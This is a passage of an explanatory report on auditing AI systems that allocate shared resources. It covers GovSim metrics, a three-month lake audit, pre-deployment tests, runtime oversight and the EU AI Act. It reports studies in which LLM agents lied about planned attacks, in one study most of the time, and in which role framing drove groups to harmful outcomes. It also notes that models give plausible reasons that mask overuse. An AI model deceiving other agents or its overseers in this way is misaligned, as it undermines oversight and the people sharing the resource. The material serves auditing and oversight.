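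Reciprocity protects an agent better, but it is dangerous on a lake. Each agent in Piche and colleagues' games had only one partner, so it could stop cooperating without hurting anyone else. A fisher who retaliates by overfishing also harms everyone who kept to the rule. A delegate should instead keep to its quota and report the overuse to the allocator.

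## Auditing an AI that allocates a shared resource

A delegate that reports a neighbour's overuse relies on the allocator to deal with the report fairly, so somebody has to check the allocator too. Auditors need to examine the combined effect of its decisions as well as each one, because decisions that seem reasonable individually can together empty the lake.

### Why an audit has to cover whole runs

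Suppose an allocator grants each of five fishers 10.4 tons a month. That is only 0.4 tons more than each could sustainably take from a full lake, and an auditor who saw a single grant would probably approve it. But together the fishers take 52 tons a month, and the stock falls from 100 tons to 96, then to 88, 72 and 40. In the fifth month they take everything that is left.

For much the same reason, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues treat the whole run as the unit of analysis in their study of the shared energy reserve. Each run contained 96 turns, one for each of four agents in each of 24 rounds. They count these turns as one observation because all the agents drew on the same reserve and each round began with whatever the previous one had left.

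An auditor should count how many simulated runs in a row go well. After ten, the auditor still can't rule out a failure rate of about one in four, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate of 5 per cent or more takes 59 successes in a row.

### What to measure

Piatti and colleagues used several measures in GovSim because no single number can describe everything that happens in the game. Four of the measures below are theirs, with overuse adjusted to count the group's total catch. The last comes from the energy study. *T* is the number of rounds, *N* is the number of users, and *Rᵢ* is the amount user *i* takes over the whole run.

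- The survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasts to the final round, counts a lake that ends the year with 6 tons the same as a full one.
- Efficiency is the total harvest divided by *T* × *f*(0), where *f*(0) is the sustainable threshold at the start. Any result above 1 counts as 1, so overfishing can earn a perfect score over a short period.
- The Gini coefficient is Σᵢ Σⱼ |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| / (2*N* Σ*Rᵢ*). It is 0 when five fishers catch 10 tons each, and also when they catch 1 ton each.
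- Overuse is the share of rounds in which the total harvest exceeds that round's threshold. It ignores the size of the excess, so 51 tons from a full lake count the same as 100. It also ignores damage already done, since a group that takes 5 tons a month from a 10-ton lake never exceeds the threshold.
- The reserve gap is (1/*T*) Σ max(0, *M* − *S*(*t*))/*M*, where *S*(*t*) is the stock left after the harvest in round *t* and *M* is the stock that regrows fastest. Because it is an average, it can hide a late collapse. If the fishers keep the lake healthy for eleven months and empty it in the twelfth, the gap is only 0.08.

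Another weakness of the reserve gap is that it can shrink when overuse damages the resource. A battery that holds 60 kWh has an *M* of 30, so 20 kWh left at night is a gap of 0.33. If heavy use reduces the battery's capacity to 50 kWh, *M* falls to 25 and the same 20 kWh is a gap of 0.20. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore always report the loss of capacity next to the gap. They also keep their measures of physical damage separate, because a combined score would need arbitrary weights and could hide a trade-off.

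None of these measures accounts for what people need, so a district should also count how many users fell below their guaranteed minimum. In Rehm's experiment, Mistral Large 3's groups never overfished, but most of their members dropped out for lack of fish.

### An audit of three months on the lake

Here is an invented record of an AI allocator's first three months on the lake, in tons. The requests and allocations always list the five fishers in the same order.

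| Month | Stock at start | Requests | Allocations | Total taken | Threshold | Left in the lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 11, 11, 11, 11, 12 | 56 | 50 | 44 |
| 2 | 88 | 12, 13, 13, 14, 16 | 11, 11, 11, 12, 11 | 56 | 44 | 32 |
| 3 | 64 | 13, 13, 14, 15, 17 | 11, 11, 12, 11, 11 | 56 | 32 | 8 |

Each of the 15 allocations is smaller than the request, so the allocator seems to be restraining the fishers. It also treats them almost equally. Over the three months, two fishers receive 33 tons and three receive 34, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.007. The lake is still open, with 16 tons at the start of the fourth month. The group has caught 168 tons, more than the 150 it could have taken sustainably, so efficiency is 1, the maximum.

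The other two measures show the problem. The total exceeded the threshold in all three months. The lake's stock regrows fastest at 50 tons, and the harvests left it 6, 18 and 42 tons below that level. The reserve gap is therefore (0.12 + 0.36 + 0.84)/3 = 0.44, which is within the range that the energy study found in its harshest condition.

The fishers gained an extra 18 tons, but they will give up 136 tons if they refill the lake with fish as fast as possible, because they have to stop fishing for two months and take only 14 tons in the third.

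A longer audit would also have made the efficiency score more informative. If the fishers empty the lake in the fourth month, their catch for the year will be 184 tons out of a possible 600, or 31 per cent. This record shows no overuse under GovSim's published formula, which is applied to each fisher's catch separately.

Real tests have produced the same combination of equality and collapse. In Piatti and colleagues' tests, groups running on Claude 3 Haiku never got past the first month, but their average Gini coefficient was about 0.09. Groups running on GPT-4o lasted much longer, with a barely different score of about 0.06.

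The Gini coefficient is still worth calculating. If the allocator had given one fisher all 50 tons every month, the other four measures would have been perfect and the Gini coefficient would have been 0.8.

### Tests before the AI controls anything

A district can test an allocator on simulated users before connecting it to a gate. The most informative tests change one thing and keep the rest of the run the same.

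One such test swaps the names on users' requests. If an auditor puts the large farm's name on the household's request for 5 units, and the household's name on the farm's request for 30, each request should receive the same allocation as before. The requests should be realistic and varied, because the race and gender gaps in Lukk's study appeared mainly when people's situations also differed.

Describing who the agents are can completely change how a group behaves. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, gave four agents the roles of industrialist, government, activist and citizen. Each agent made one choice, such as whether to pollute, in each of 53 invented policy situations. The researchers varied whether the agents read a short description of their role's motives and whether they saw a full table of payoffs. They used four small open models and repeated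 each combination five times.

In 12 of the situations, the payoffs favoured the harmful choices. When the groups had role descriptions, they almost never settled on the harmful outcome, even when they could see the payoffs. When the researchers removed the descriptions and showed the payoffs, Qwen2.5-32B's groups reached the harmful outcome in 90 per cent of runs and Qwen2.5-7B's in 65 per cent, while the Llama and Mistral groups never did.

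An auditor who tested the Qwen agents only with role descriptions would have learned little about how they behave without them. The audit therefore has to use the exact prompt the district will use, and the district has to repeat the audit whenever somebody edits that prompt.

Another test is to describe the same shortage in different words. Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven versions of the role descriptions with the payoffs unchanged. Each situation produced between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes on average, and some produced five. Some of this variation may be random, because their statistical test compares models and doesn't compare different wordings with repeats of the same wording. An auditor can separate the effect of wording from randomness by running each version several times.

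*Framing the commons* describes a similar experiment in which AI agents discussed how strictly to limit water use in a farming river basin. The researchers varied the role descriptions and how the information was presented across eight runs. In seven of them, the agents backed the looser limits, although the material clearly described drought risk, water shortages and crop losses. The whole group chose the stricter limits only when the discussion centred on responsibility for the basin's long-term health. Eight runs are too few to show how reliable that effect is, but it is consistent with Rehm's ballots, where a short note changed most of the votes.

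The auditor should also inflate one request. Suppose the allocator has 50 tons to divide in the first month of the record, and the last fisher asks for 30 tons instead of 15. Under capped equal shares, she still gets 10 tons, but under proportional cuts, her share rises from 11.4 to 18.5 tons.

Delegates may mislead one another as well as the allocator. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 GPT-5-mini agents that used up a shared natural resource and could attack their neighbours to seize industrial capacity. Each turn, an agent could announce whom it would attack next, if anyone. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did, and found that 44 per cent were false when agents had no permission to lie and 65 per cent were false when they had it.

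Most of the false announcements were empty threats or named the wrong target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in no more than about 2 per cent of cases. The researchers count every mismatch as a lie, so their figures include agents that changed their plans. A war game is also very different from a request for water. But an auditor can easily copy the method by comparing what each delegate says it will take with what the meter records.

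Agents that could see how truthful their neighbours had been lied about as often as those that couldn't, but their groups preserved more of the resource. When agents had no permission to lie, groups with these records preserved 54 per cent of it, compared with 40 per cent for groups without them. An allocator is probably still better off relying on meters than on a delegate's reputation.

The next test gives the allocator a false stock reading, for example 100 tons at the start of the third month. The previous harvest left 32 tons, which can't have grown to more than 64. A good allocator would notice the contradiction, ask for a second reading and use the lower figure in the meantime.

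In Bhandary and colleagues' experiments, when the resource was plentiful, groups of agents that knew its true size had 57 per cent of it left at the end, while groups that didn't know had 73 per cent left. The researchers think the agents became less careful once they knew the stock was safe. If so, a wrongly high reading could do even more harm, which makes this test important. However, the comparison rests on only five runs of each kind.

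All of these agents had also read the false claim that green energy would restore the resource. Since no group received a correct account, the study can't show how much the false claim affected them. An auditor could find out by using the false claim in half of the runs and a correct account in the other half.

To test enforcement, the auditor can add a simulated defector who lands 20 tons whenever she is allocated 10. The allocator should detect the missing fish, reduce the next month's total and ask for an explanation before it penalises her. The auditor has reason to watch several measures during this test, because when Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of a greedy newcomer, efficiency dropped from 55 to 31 per cent but their measure of overuse rose only from 10.8 to 15.7 per cent.

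Finally, the auditor should test the allocator with slower regrowth, because it may pass only when the resource is plentiful. Every model in the energy study would have passed a test with plenty of energy. If the fish left in the lake increase by half each month instead of doubling, the most that can be taken sustainably from a full lake drops from 50 tons a month to 33. An allocator that has only learned to hand out 50 tons a month will empty this lake in the third month.

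### Checks while the system is running

Someone other than the allocator's operator should measure the stock. On the lake, the fishers could pay for a monthly survey and compare it with the stock expected from the allocator's records. After the second month's harvest, the remaining 32 tons should double to 64. If the survey finds only 50, either the fish bred badly or somebody took about 7 tons that nobody recorded.

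The allocator also needs a log that lets an outsider repeat each calculation. Each entry should contain the request, the stock reading and its source, the month's limit, the amount granted, the reason, and the versions of the model and prompt. The stated reason alone is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for any of the 15 allocations in the three-month record, such as "slightly below the amount requested, in line with other users".

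Comparing the allocations with a simple published rule is probably the most useful routine check. Suppose the rule is to divide the month's threshold equally, with nobody receiving more than they requested. The allocator in the record exceeded the rule's total by 6 tons in the first month, 12 in the second and 24 in the third. Anyone could have detected this growing excess with simple arithmetic. The players in Koster and colleagues' study also preferred a rule they could understand to a trained network.

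The AI can have good reasons to depart from the rule. It might give one fisher less while her boat is under repair and let the others have the rest of her share. It could make small changes like this by itself and record why, but a person should have to approve any total above the threshold.

A user who thinks her share is wrong should be able to read her log entry and ask a person to correct it. The correction should come within days, because her crop could die while she waits. The district should publish how many people appeal and how many succeed. If small farms win most of the appeals, the allocator probably has a fault that correcting individual cases won't fix.

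However, appeals are a poor way to protect the fish stock. Every fisher in the three-month record was receiving more than her sustainable share, so none had a reason to appeal.

One named person, with a named deputy, should have the power to suspend the allocator under a short list of conditions. These might include an unapproved total above the threshold, two stock readings that differ by more than a tenth, or a reserve gap above 0.1 in a single month. The last condition would have stopped the allocator after its first month, when the gap was 0.12. The lake would then have held 88 tons of fish, and the fishers could have let it refill by limiting their catch to 38 tons for one month.

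If the AI is suspended, an ordinary program should run the gates by the published rule until the investigation is over, so that the suspension doesn't cut off the water or leave the gates open. Whoever decides whether to suspend the AI should have no financial stake in keeping it running, so an employee of the company that sells it would be a bad choice.

### Who should see which records

Publishing every meter reading would make cheating as hard to hide as it was among the irrigators Trawick studied, but detailed readings also show when a family is asleep or away from home. It makes sense to publish less detail about households than about farms.

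| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Everyone, including people downstream | Stock readings, total harvest, the month's limit, the rule, the audit measures, and the number and results of appeals |
| All users of the resource | Each farm's monthly allocation and recorded use, but only a combined figure for households |
| Each user | Her own complete record, including the reasons for her allocations |
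| People hearing an appeal | The records that bear on that case |
| The auditor | Every entry, with codes in place of names |
| The software supplier | Entries connected with a fault, without names |

Codes offer little protection in a small group. If only one farm on the canal ever asks for 30 units, everyone knows whose request it is. The auditor therefore needs a duty of confidentiality too, and the district should delete detailed household readings once the period for appeals and audits ends.

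Delegates' instructions may also reveal a farmer's finances or plans, which is another reason to open them only after a suspected violation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act covers these safety components because their failure could endanger lives on a large scale and seriously disrupt ordinary life, according to Recital 55 in its preamble.

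The supplier of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, document how it works, and build it to keep logs automatically, allow human oversight, and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, keep the logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if it appears to endanger people. These duties resemble several of the checks above.

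But the Act gives users of infrastructure fewer rights than people affected by other high-risk systems. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system, but it excludes critical infrastructure. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights, with the same exception.

Most allocators will probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* sets out three conditions from the European Commission's draft guidelines, all of which a system has to meet:

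1. Its intended use is as a safety component, which means that it directly protects the infrastructure against physical harm or damage.
2. It serves the management and operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
3. The organisation using it is one that the authorities have designated as a critical entity under a separate EU directive.

Systems that only improve efficiency or cost don't meet the first condition. *Critical Infrastructure*, the European Commission's page of practical examples, lists as high-risk an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network, a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, and a system that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about distributing load or shutting down. It excludes systems that forecast demand to optimise the grid. It also excludes systems that forecast grid imbalances, even though the Commission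 accepts that a malfunction in one could affect the grid's stability.

On that reading, an AI that divides irrigation water among ten farms or a shared battery among four households would not normally be high-risk, because its job is to share out a supply. A small irrigation district is also unlikely to be a designated critical entity. A large water company's AI could be high-risk if it both allocates water and controls the pressure in the pipes.

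The boundary is not settled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act's definition of a safety component also covers a component whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. An allocator that could mistakenly cut off a town's drinking water arguably fits that definition, even if nobody bought it as a safety device.

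The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for AI in critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

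According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities have to bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. A private water company that installs an allocator before the 2027 date and leaves its design alone might therefore never have to comply.

A district that wants logs, outside audits and a power to suspend will usually have to put them in its contract with the supplier. McCann FitzGerald notes that operators can demand high-risk standards in their purchasing documents, and a district can do this even if its allocator is not high-risk under the Act. It should do so before signing, because a supplier has little reason to open its records afterwards.
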